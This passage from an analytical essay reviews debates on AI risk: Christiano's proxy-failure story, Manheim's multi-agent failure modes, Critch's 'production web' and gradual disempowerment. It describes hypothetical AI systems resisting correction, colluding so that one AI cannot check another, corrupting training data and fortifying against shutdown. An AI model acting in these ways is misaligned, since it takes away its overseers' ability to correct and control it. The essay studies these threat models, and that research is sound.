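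There is still a good reply to the commenter, whose argument holds only if people can still find and fix the faults. Christiano's fourth premise, that systems outgrow human understanding, contradicts this. Suppose the engineers who could rebuild a country's automated tax system have retired, nobody has trained successors, and every figure the government consults looks healthy because some system is optimising it. The country is then stuck with the tax system and its faults, even though that system has never tried to gain influence over anyone. The comparison with farming does not help here, because a farmer can see when a harvest has failed.

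The obstacles may not have to last for centuries either. In the climate case a few decades were enough, because irreversible changes were happening in the meantime. Christiano thinks it quite plausible that growth will accelerate so sharply that large investment in alignment begins only five to ten years before the change becomes runaway. Afterwards, people might have permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect what was happening, especially away from Earth, while everything still looked fine to them.

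This reply succeeds only in part. It shows that a society could go without repair for a long time even if nothing in it sought power. For the failure to be permanent, something must also defeat every later attempt at repair, including attempts by people who have relearned the old skills or built better tools for inspecting the systems. Complexity alone does not guarantee that. An irreversible physical change might do it, and so might an opponent. Power-seeking is therefore not strictly necessary for lock-in, but nobody in this debate gave a convincing reason to expect permanent lock-in without it. Another participant thought a disaster without deliberate power-seeking was more probable than one with it, because it requires fewer assumptions. That follows only if the disaster would still happen without those assumptions, which is the point in dispute.

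Pursuing a proxy can also lead to power-seeking. A system that optimises a public security score can resist being switched off without valuing power for its own sake. It needs to make plans, predict that influence would help, and optimise for results far enough ahead for that influence to matter. The automated police service does not meet the last condition because its deadline is daily. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Clarke's essay, expected developers to build systems that meet all three, because long-term planning greatly helps anyone seeking economic, political or military gain. Each developer would benefit in the short run, but the combined result would be a disaster.

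### Narrow tools or capable planners

Some readers have been surprised that Christiano puts power-seeking at the centre of a story about bad targets. Only the second half of his essay discusses systems that seek influence, so readers can easily conclude that the first half is about simple tools. An AI researcher read it this way in a survey of dangers that do not require AI to act as an autonomous agent. He thought Christiano was claiming that competition would push society into using narrow AI trained on easy metrics until the harm became catastrophic, and he did not believe it.

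He argued that a narrow system could not do what Christiano described, because an AI system would need reasoning about as powerful and general as a person's to hide the failures of law enforcement for years despite inventive opposition. But a system that general could probably learn a vague goal from instructions, as people do, and would not have to optimise a crude metric. He also doubted that competition was so fierce. The largest technology companies have huge reserves of cash, governments already regulate finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller harms, and an unprecedented catastrophe ought to produce unprecedented support for stopping it.

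Christiano answered that he had not meant to distinguish narrow systems from agents. The systems in both halves of his essay understand the world in detail. People do the trial and error. They cannot see how a system works, so they try many and keep whichever scores best. Christiano was agnostic about whether a system chosen this way would pursue the score itself or some other aim it had picked up in training, and thought it made little difference. The researcher then added a note to his post saying that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that section.

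Much of his criticism still holds after the correction. A system able to plan for years might well have learned to do what people want, and neither man claimed to know how likely this is. Christiano said that, assuming developers really tried, he was happy to argue to pessimists that the probability was at least 25 or 50 per cent, and to optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 per cent.

They also disagreed about how well people could check a system after deploying it. The researcher expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems for years. Such evidence takes far too much work to gather for use in training, so a system would have had no practice at faking it. Christiano thought that developers would keep trying training methods until some did well on the later checks too, which would make those checks less independent than they seemed. His argument applies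 the fifth premise to the auditors' evidence as well.

The researcher also asked why millions of optimisers with different goals would all push in one direction, when they might mostly cancel each other out. This is a strong objection for most corrections. If a government shuts down one firm's trading system, rival firms' systems stand to gain and have no reason to defend it. But if a correction threatened all the systems at once, each could lose, whatever its target. The opposition Christiano describes is therefore most plausible against the largest corrections, and even then only from systems that can foresee the loss.

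### Using AI to undo the damage

Lock-in is also less likely if, as Carl Shulman objected, people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to undo such harms. The same technology that makes proxies dangerous would then also make them easier to repair. Shah made a similar point in the discussion under Christiano's essay, saying that the story seemed to hold human reasoning at its present strength, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. Shulman could imagine only one lasting mixture of human and AI control, a patchwork of countries in which, for instance, AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI remained under human control.

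Christiano did not answer this comment in the thread, although another participant asked him to, but what he had written just before it is relevant. His median forecast was that people would avoid catastrophe, so he and Shulman were arguing about the less likely cases in which they do not. In the median failure, Christiano said, people would still have AI good enough to prevent, for a long time, overt disasters such as systems tampering with sensors or killing people. Most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that leave hints, and a weaker AI could spot them. He thought this protection would eventually break down, but quite late. This is the halfway condition that Shulman considered unstable, in which AI is trustworthy enough to prevent obvious harm but does not give people back control over where society is going.

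The participant who asked for an answer offered his own, which was that a somewhat aligned system asked to make AI more aligned might aim at the wrong thing there too. People would be safe if they could check its solutions, but he argued that supervising AI would then have been fairly easy from the start. This seems to go too far, since people can often verify an answer they could never have found. But it does mean that Shulman's remedy is least reliable where people cannot judge even a finished solution, which is where Christiano's fourth premise is most nearly true.

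Christiano also told Shulman that the period in his story might be short. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole output) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He admitted that the first half of his essay was misleading about this, particularly its last sentence, which skips to humanity spreading through the stars. He had focused on the period because he thought it was people's last chance to do something. An AI takeover might follow about a year after it.

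Such a short period would change how much each of the five mechanisms matters. Lobbying and honest disagreement routinely delay corrections for a year or two, which would be long enough. Deskilling would matter less because it is slower. If a country closed its medical schools, its doctors would still remember how to treat patients for decades. A slower transition would give skills time to decay, but it would also give people many more chances to notice the problem and try again.

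Clarke was uncertain whether a fast or slow transition would be safer. If the effects of climate change had appeared faster, governments would probably have responded sooner. But institutions move slowly even when alarmed, so Clarke thought a fast transition might be worse on balance. To prepare for either, Clarke recommended publishing a clear description of the early warning signs in advance, so that institutions would be more likely to act on them.

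## How agents defeat each other's measures

An optimiser can spoil another agent's measure by acting on the same system, even if it neither foresees a correction nor cares about one. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) sorts the ways this can happen into five modes. It defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could have done well harms its own interests because of what other agents do. This requires neither malice nor a breakdown of the wider system. The agent that fails can be a regulator, so the five modes also cover ways a correction can go wrong.

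Manheim gives an electricity market as an example of a failing regulator. Some grids set output and prices with a linear optimisation program. He explains that because power companies know the program's criteria, a company that owns plants or lines can schedule maintenance for times when a shortage will raise the price. He says that the American energy company Enron did this, and that it was legal. The program still finds the best prices for the plants available, after the company has chosen which to take offline.

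Manheim uses the market example to illustrate only this kind of manipulation. With some invented variations, the example can also show what each of his five modes would mean for a regulator.

### How a measure fails with one agent

The five modes build on an earlier list of the ways Goodhart's law operates, by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises that list as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The extremal kind has two forms, so without the adversarial kind the list contains four failures that can happen to an agent acting alone:

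- *Regressional inaccuracy*: the measure differs from the goal by some random error, so an optimiser that picks the highest scores also picks large errors.
- *Extremal model insufficiency*: the optimiser's model omits factors that come to dominate the system once optimisation has pushed it far enough.
- *Extremal regime change*: optimisation pushes the system past a point where the relation between measure and goal changes, and the optimiser's model does not include that change.
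- *Causal model failure*: the optimiser has the causes wrong, so its intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind of proxy failure. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to score answers may treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

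The same kind of failure can be mild or severe, depending on how a measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the simplest regressional case, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, in which the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are fairly common, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with worse results.

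### Harm without an opponent

In *accidental steering*, several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and the combined effect is one of the four failures above. In Manheim's model of group over-optimisation, the measure equals the goal up to a limit *a*, beyond which the relation reverses. Each agent can raise the measure by less than *a*, but together they can raise it past *a*.

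Suppose the limit *a* is 10 and three agents each push by 4. One agent alone brings both the measure and the goal to 4, and two bring both to 8. All three bring the measure to 12. Past the limit, Manheim's formula makes the goal equal to 10 minus the measure, so the goal falls to −2.

An inspector who tested these agents one at a time would pass all three, because none comes near the limit alone. Capping each agent at 3 would keep the total at 9, but she would have to lower the cap to 2 if two more agents arrived. She therefore has to know how many agents there are and what they are all pushing on, which may be much harder than testing any one of them.

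Manheim gives a real example in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. The incident did little harm, but it shows that simple agents can produce a runaway process.

An electricity grid might have 10 units of spare capacity when three owners each take 4 units out of service for repairs in the same week. Each repair is sensible, but together they leave the grid 2 units short. The regulator could also be one of the three agents. If two companies have already raised a measure to 8 and the regulator, meaning well, raises it by another 4, the goal falls from 8 to −2. The correction would then have failed because it was badly designed, not because the companies resisted it.

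*Coordination failure* occurs when agents clash even though their goals could be compatible. In Manheim's model, agents with limited funds bid for a fixed resource, which is divided in proportion to their bids. They use their remaining money to exploit what they won. If two research groups with 10 each both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Neither can easily lower its bid alone, since a group that bids 1 against 5 gets only a sixth of the resource. Manheim's real-world example is grant-seeking, which takes effort away from scientific work and, he says, sometimes causes a net loss.

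Regulators can get into the same position. If the operators of two neighbouring grids bid for the same reserve plants to avoid blackouts, they raise the price without producing any more power. They could agree to share the plants according to need, but then each would gain by overstating its need. Manheim notes that agents can also exploit coordination mechanisms, and that algorithmic game theory, which studies how to design them, can prevent this only in some cases.

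### Harm with an opponent

Manheim's third mode, *adversarial misalignment* (also called adversarial optimisation), occurs when a victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent understands the victim well enough to pick cases that the model handles badly. In one toy model, the victim wants a high value of *x* but sees only a noisy reading of it, *X*. The noise grows with a second quantity, *y*, which only the opponent can see. The opponent wants *x* to be low, so it steers the victim towards cases where *y* is large. The victim then picks the case with the highest reading, which is high mostly because of noise. A regulator who pays extra for plants with good reliability scores could lose money this way if a company knew which of its plants had erratic scores and entered only those.

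In a second model, the opponent chooses its measure after the victim does. The victim maximises *G*<sub>V</sub> + *X*, its own goal plus an irrelevant factor. The opponent adopts the measure *G*<sub>O</sub> × *X*, its own goal multiplied by the same factor. If *X* averages zero, the opponent's measure is useless by itself, because a high value is as likely to come from two negative numbers as from two positive ones. But the victim's selection favours states where *X* is high, and in those states a high value of the opponent's measure indicates success for the opponent. Manheim calls this choice of measure purely parasitic, since it works only because the victim is optimising.

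His real examples include traders who make genuine trades to start a price movement, lure others into buying or selling, and profit from the change. The Enron case also belongs here, because the company could plan its outages around a market pricing rule it already knew. This was adaptation in the sense used earlier, because Enron's profits depended on the rule staying in force.

An agent that adapts successfully to a measure can gain a motive to oppose correction, like the one Clarke saw in executives who profit from AI systems. In Manheim's models, the victim never tries to revise its measure, so the models cannot show whether an opponent could prevent a revision.

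*Input spoofing and filtering* corrupt the evidence a victim learns from. In the toy model, the victim builds its picture of the world from public data and uses it to choose its actions. The opponent either generates false events (spoofing) or hides true ones (filtering). Some traders, for example, illegally post orders they intend to cancel, so that others see demand that does not exist. The long crime-report form in Donald Hobson's example is filtering, because every report that arrives is true but many crime victims never send one. A power company could do either to a regulator, by inventing a breakdown or by not disclosing that a plant was ready to run.

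The regulator can respond with better detection, but agents may then adapt to evade it, and the cycle may repeat. One result suggests that better detection can reduce the harm from cheating even if the cheating never stops. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing became less effective at misleading the market as it adapted to evade successively better detectors. They compare this to a spammer who gets past a filter with strange spellings that also weaken the message. They also caution that more sophisticated strategies could emerge.

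In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the victim's reward function, alter its output, or change the data and labels it learns from. Manheim gives an example from research, in which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert severely degraded the performance of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, by changing a limited number of its training labels.

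Goal co-option is the mode closest to what Christiano fears, because the opponent takes over the means of correction. A company that supplied the electricity regulator's software could change the pricing formula or make every audit come out clean. This would be opposition if the company did it to stop the regulator from acting. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story do much the same when they replace the training data with images of perfect news. Manheim's definition concerns control of a technical system, but a company could get a similar result by successfully lobbying for a more lenient formula.

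### Possible failures and common ones

A toy model can prove that a failure is possible under stated conditions. In the group over-optimisation model, failure requires only a limit and enough agents, so a collection of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. The model does not establish how many real systems have such a limit or how close they are to it.

Manheim's real cases cannot provide those numbers either, because he chose them to illustrate the modes. Estimating how often regulators lose to spoofing, for instance, would also require counting the regulators who faced it and coped. Even counting the failures would take some care, because Manheim classifies luring traders as adversarial misalignment when the trades are genuine and as spoofing when the orders are false. He considers his list conceptually complete but notes that it omits agents who manipulate others indirectly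 and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system.

Manheim described the failures seen by then as minimally disruptive. He expected them to get worse as agents became more sophisticated and more numerous, but the classification itself cannot support that forecast. Measurements of one kind of failure may not help much with another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quickly optimisation makes a learned score unreliable. It used models too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that its curves might not hold for systems that could.

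### Whether a simpler controller must fail

Manheim also argues that such failures are inevitable, based partly on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the theorem, which they stated in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Manheim relies on what he calls its contrapositive, that if a system is more complex than the controller's model of it, any attempt to control it will be imperfect. Every model of a power grid or an economy is a simplification, so by this argument no regulator could control either perfectly.

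The theorem itself is narrower. A system is in some state, the regulator takes an action, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by shifting towards whichever is already more common, so it was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one of them are unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule with one action for each state. That rule is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

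Such a rule can be very crude. If two actions are enough to keep the outcome steady, a switch with two positions can be an optimal regulator of a system with a million states. The theorem does not relate the controller's complexity to the system's, so Manheim's conclusion does not follow from it. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, because a grid that blacked out completely every evening would have perfectly regular outcomes.

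In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, published on LessWrong, johnswentworth (2023) called the original paper's title perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves *as if* it first worked out the system's state and then chose its action, but it need not do so internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep part of the idea that a good regulator needs a model by showing that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having one.

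A more serious limitation for policy resistance is that the proof takes the frequencies of the system's states as given. Conant and Ashby allow these frequencies to drift slowly, in which case the regulator needs a model that changes with them. But the proof does not cover frequencies that change in response to the regulator's rule, as they do when a power company reschedules its outages because of the rule.

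Conant and Ashby also say that regulation by error can only be partial, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, which is regulation by error because the blood must cool first. Sensors in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can respond before its temperature falls. People who patch a proxy after seeing the damage are regulating by error. To do better, they would have to understand the causes, which Christiano expects to become too hard. Still, partial regulation is often enough for the cow, and it may be enough for proxies too.

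Manheim also relies on a sounder reason to expect imperfect control. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A regulator is such an agent, so its model will always leave something out. But the resulting loss could range from a trivial share of a reform's benefit to all of it.

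Manheim's discussion of poker shows that an agent may not need a perfect model to win. He counts 2.8 trillion possible situations in two-player Texas Hold'em before any betting, and over a thousand times as many with three players. Betting makes the game much more complex, because players must work out what the others are thinking and when they are bluffing. Nobody has come close to fully solving the two-player game without betting limits, yet an AI program has beaten top professionals at it. The program needed only a better model than its opponents had. Manheim expects agents with more accurate models of their opponents to manipulate simpler ones. A regulator's prospects therefore depend on whether its understanding keeps up with that of the agents it regulates, which is Christiano's fourth premise.

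### Collusion and commitment

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, start from what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but partly overlap miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The report adds seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

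- unequal information
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the group has
- weaknesses in security

Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the most similar earlier work, but say that over-optimisation does not neatly capture every factor. Selection pressures, for example, determine which agents stay in use, and they are central to Andrew Critch's story of a "production web" of automated companies.

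Collusion is not one of Manheim's five modes, but it threatens any regulator who relies on rivals to keep each other honest. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. Unlike a toy model, the study measures the size of a real effect, though only for German petrol. Many AI safety proposals have a similar weakness, because they use one AI system to check another and fail if the two cooperate.

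The report also covers correcting a system that is already running in more detail than Manheim does. Regulators could require automatic pauses, or make agents return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold. They could also limit how much agents learn at a time, or how many agents interact. In the group over-optimisation model, admitting only two agents would keep the total at 8. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too sharply, as prices did in 2010, when the American market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The great advantage of a halt is that nobody needs to know which agent caused the trouble. But its trigger is also a proxy, so a failure that leaves prices steady will not set it off.

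Other corrections may be harder to make after deployment. Hammond and colleagues warned that people may be unable to restrain open-source agents after release, and that developers and infrastructure are spread across many jurisdictions. Manheim thought that once unsafe systems were in wide use, safer designs could not stop the failures unless people recalled the unsafe systems. Agents might also become so dependent on one another that the group acted to preserve itself, even if no single agent did. Hammond and colleagues considered this speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

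Someone might deliberately build a system that nobody can correct, because a threat or promise is more credible if its maker cannot withdraw it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was meant to deter an attack, and an easy way to call off the launch would have made it less convincing. AI agents could make such commitments in many more settings, and an owner who gave up the power to intervene would have an advantage over one who kept it.

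## Competitive pressure that no single agent controls

A company that keeps the power to stop its AI system may lose business to one that has given up that power, even if both would rather keep it. If either company closed, its replacement would face the same incentive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its parts.

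### Why replacing one agent changes little

Critch's example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because, although those in front choose the route and those behind follow, people can swap places without changing the destination. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that person alone.

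Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, some feedback that brings it back on course after a disturbance. In an economy, competition can do this. Suppose ten freight companies are automating and a regulator closes the one that has gone furthest. Its customers need another carrier, and the second most automated company can probably offer them the best price. The other nine companies have the same reason to automate as before. Making one company's AI more cautious would work no better if its customers then left. Clarke's police chief faces much the same pressure, because dropping a flawed program would hurt her career.

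Replacing the machine with a person may not help either. Critch imagines two countries that deter each other with systems for detecting an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people monitor the systems with orders to retaliate against any perceived attack, so a malfunction has the same result. More reliable detectors would make the war less likely, but the countries would still threaten each other with annihilation.

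Repairs can also form such a process. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects others, and Critch thinks patching it often requires adding more tight couplings. But he does not consider all these processes harmful. He would welcome market-like competition to find regulatory solutions for AI, since it might help regulation keep up with the technology, regardless of who devised each rule.

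### The production web

In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that can plan and handle ordinary language. Managers use it to run their staff, and soon it does almost all of a manager's job. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, and those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Each company in effect maximises production in its industry, and people have an abundance of cheap goods.

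People try to keep or regain control at several points:

| What people try | What stops them |
|---|---|
| Some companies keep people in charge of decisions | They fall behind their automated rivals |
| Regulators audit the automated companies | The companies have switched to digital currencies because banks were too slow, so there is little paper trail |
| Governments demand detailed reports on spending and its benefit to society | Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance |
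| Critics try to show in court that the companies do harm | Antitrust law relies on a consumer welfare standard, and consumers are getting plentiful cheap goods |
| Citizens ask governments to shut the companies down | A shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them |
| Humanity finally agrees that the companies threaten its survival | Their facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with people's basic needs |

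The companies then deplete or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

The demand for reports and the appeal for a shutdown come from a variant in which some banks automate and keep pace with the companies. In another variant, which ends the same way, software replaces engineers before managers. The companies can escape control only if banks and governments eventually fall behind, but how and when that happens does not matter.

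These failures differ in kind. The companies adopt digital currencies for speed, so the loss of the paper trail is a side effect, not a response to the auditors. Moving to a country with looser rules is adaptation. The court case fails because the law uses a poor proxy, which a legislature could in principle replace.

The defended facilities are harder to classify. In a faster variant of the story, the companies are run entirely by software, and three of them cover the Earth with factories and fortify their territories against one another. These fortifications also keep out people who come to shut the factories down, although the companies would have built them even if nobody had tried to do so. Adaptation can therefore produce physical obstacles as strong as those built to resist correction. The same variant also includes opposition, because homeowners receive free cars and yachts to deter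 them from supporting regulation.

### Why would an aligned firm harm its owners?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked why any of these companies would maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. A company with well-aligned AI would also automate, trade with the others and produce about as efficiently as they did. Competition may determine how much the machines invest, but the owners can still choose what to do with the proceeds. Christiano also wondered why an automated chief executive that served the board would not explain to it where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served people ought to work as hard to secure them as others worked to build factories.

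Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions in line with what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the directors less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may be one obstacle.

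To show why small imperfections matter, Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The comparison assumes that errors compound and that nobody corrects them. The figure would never fall below about 0.90 if a board meeting restored it to 1 after every thousand decisions. The argument therefore depends on boards giving up their checks, which Critch attributes to competition.

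Christiano disputed that such a system was only slightly misaligned. He said that an AI keeping its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He read the production web as mainly a story about AI that fails the people it works for.

### How much does it cost to look after people?

Critch then claimed more generally that entities that use resources only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete entities that also want something else, such as good relationships with their children. If so, competition could gradually remove human aims from the economy even if many owners still held them.

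Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. He gave the example of a person who saves 95 per cent in an economy where the average is 99 per cent. He said the person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Taxes and wars usually move much more wealth than that.

A simple model shows what his answer depends on. Suppose all owners earn the same rate of return and their wealth grows in proportion to the part of the return they reinvest. If owners on average reinvest a fraction *S* and the economy grows *N*-fold, an owner who reinvests a fraction *s* keeps

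*N*<sup>*s*/*S* − 1</sup>

of her original share. With Christiano's figures this is 0.69, a loss of about a third, which is even milder than his estimate. But an owner who reinvested only half her returns would keep about 1 per cent of her original share. The danger therefore depends on how much an owner has to give up in order to look after people.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger advantage early on, while several powers were still competing to develop AI. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to favour efficiency over everything else, too subtly to alarm the leaders of either side. The subculture makes A more productive, and B copies it to keep up. The efficiency-minded parts of both societies cooperate with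 each other better than the two societies as a whole do.

That last step is the weakest. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that American and Chinese widget makers might produce more widgets if they shared their methods freely, but an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them. Selection would therefore favour firms that bargained hard, and America would want them to. Critch answered that two companies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He thought the parts of a company that were best at such deals would also care less about people, because competition would have selected them for speed and simplicity. But companies that did care about people could make the same deal, so the example does not show why they would fall behind.

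Carl Shulman thought good alignment between each AI and its owner would basically block these scenarios. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries over threats much smaller than human extinction. If their AI advisers told them honestly that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including the leaders, they would have strong reasons to make a deal, and only a few parties would need to agree. Shulman thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably would not.

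Another participant suggested a way round this. Governments might delegate military decisions to AI systems that were honest but overrated their own skill at bargaining. The systems would recommend threats that left no room to back down, and leaders would believe them because they had seen them do well at other tasks. Shulman doubted that anyone would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at forecasting a war.

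### Correcting the systems or the bargain

Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about what makes it expensive to keep human values in a competitive economy. Christiano expected the cost to be extremely low unless it proved hard to make an AI do what its owner wants. Critch expected the difficulty of reaching agreements to add a separate, high cost.

If Christiano is right, people should correct the goals of the individual systems. A faithful AI would warn its owner of a coming disaster, and the owner would be able to act on the warning. If Critch is right, this correction could succeed in every company and the owners would still tell their systems to skip the checks. The owners would need ways to verify one another's conduct and jointly commit to a slower pace. Critch considered both kinds of correction valuable and arguably necessary. He recommended that new researchers work on bargaining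 because companies already had commercial reasons to work on alignment.

Christiano is more convincing than Critch about companies whose AI really does serve its owners, because Critch never showed how competition alone would turn such companies against their owners. But Christiano's reply to Critch assumes that AI does serve its owners, and his own 2019 essay expects that assumption to fail because it describes AI that is good at measurable goals and poor at the rest. When the assumption fails, competition matters a great deal. Shulman called it the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

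### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed reasonably well aligned with human interests because they needed people to thrive. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, that reason disappears, and people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power.

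Companies have needed workers, who influence what companies produce by spending their wages. As AI replaces human labour, people lose both their wages and their part in business decisions. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff the administration, which gives governments a reason to keep them content. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry and runs its offices with AI has less reason to do so. Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, and a society whose ideas made its members unproductive or killed them tended to be outcompeted. An economy run by machines could prosper despite such ideas, and AI could produce much of the material that spreads them.

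Each of these changes could make the others harder to correct. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, and that cultural changes alter how people behave as consumers and citizens. Suppose automation has left most people in a country without wages. The obvious political correction is to tax the automated companies and use the money to pay everyone an income. But the government may depend on those companies for its revenue, and voters may get their news from AI systems that the companies own. If the government refuses, a strike would achieve little because machines do the work.

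Such a strike would fail even if nobody tried to break it. Under gradual disempowerment, then, correction can fail without adaptation or opposition, because correctors have lost the means they once used to make others listen. Kulveit and colleagues also expect force to play a part if people rebel, since AI would strengthen the state's security services.

### Who would still have power?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson argued in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a small group that gains most of the power. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax those wages heavily, or competition might push them down to subsistence because it is easy to make more computers. This would make a few people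 very rich and leave many others with little power, but it would not disempower everyone.

Davidson applied the same reasoning to culture and the state. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to buy, and seeing others harmed by manipulative products would discourage them from buying those products. A few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment had succeeded, truthful AI assistants would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and Davidson saw no convincing reason why so few people could not agree to stop. Because the process is gradual, he also expected people to understand it better over time and to have better tools for responding.

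*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on LessWrong, prompted an exchange on this point. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, thought people would keep their power if they had AI that accepted correction, represented their interests and controlled their assets for them. One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve important collective problems, such as an arms race between several small states that each have their own AI diplomat. He was not certain the diplomats would fail, and said it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on that question.

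Greenblatt accepted that people would be in trouble if AI systems served the missions of institutions rather than the interests of individuals. A defender of the paper observed that even chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they nominally direct. This could also apply to Davidson's few dozen leaders. A president may see the danger while her party, her ministries and her own patriotism all push her to compete. Such pressure makes an agreement harder, though leaders under it have sometimes agreed to limit weapons.

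Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper's view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that do not seek power but use more than 99 per cent of the resources they handle for worthless purposes of their own. Owners deploy these systems anyway because doing so helps them gain on rivals who do not. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and most prefer an AI that plays down the danger. Countries cannot agree to stop because their AIs cannot verify that the others are trustworthy without inspecting their training data and code, which no country will allow. People could still attempt a correction for a long time in this scenario, but fewer and fewer of them want one.

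Davidson concluded that this threat was coherent but not very likely. A partly aligned AI population might not last, because millions of AI researchers working at more than 100 times human speed would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. He also noted that radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, but he expected people in this future to live much longer.

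### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues instead that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. In particular, people in these scenarios hardly resist, which he finds implausible given history. He cites the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may also be better at organising than earlier workers.

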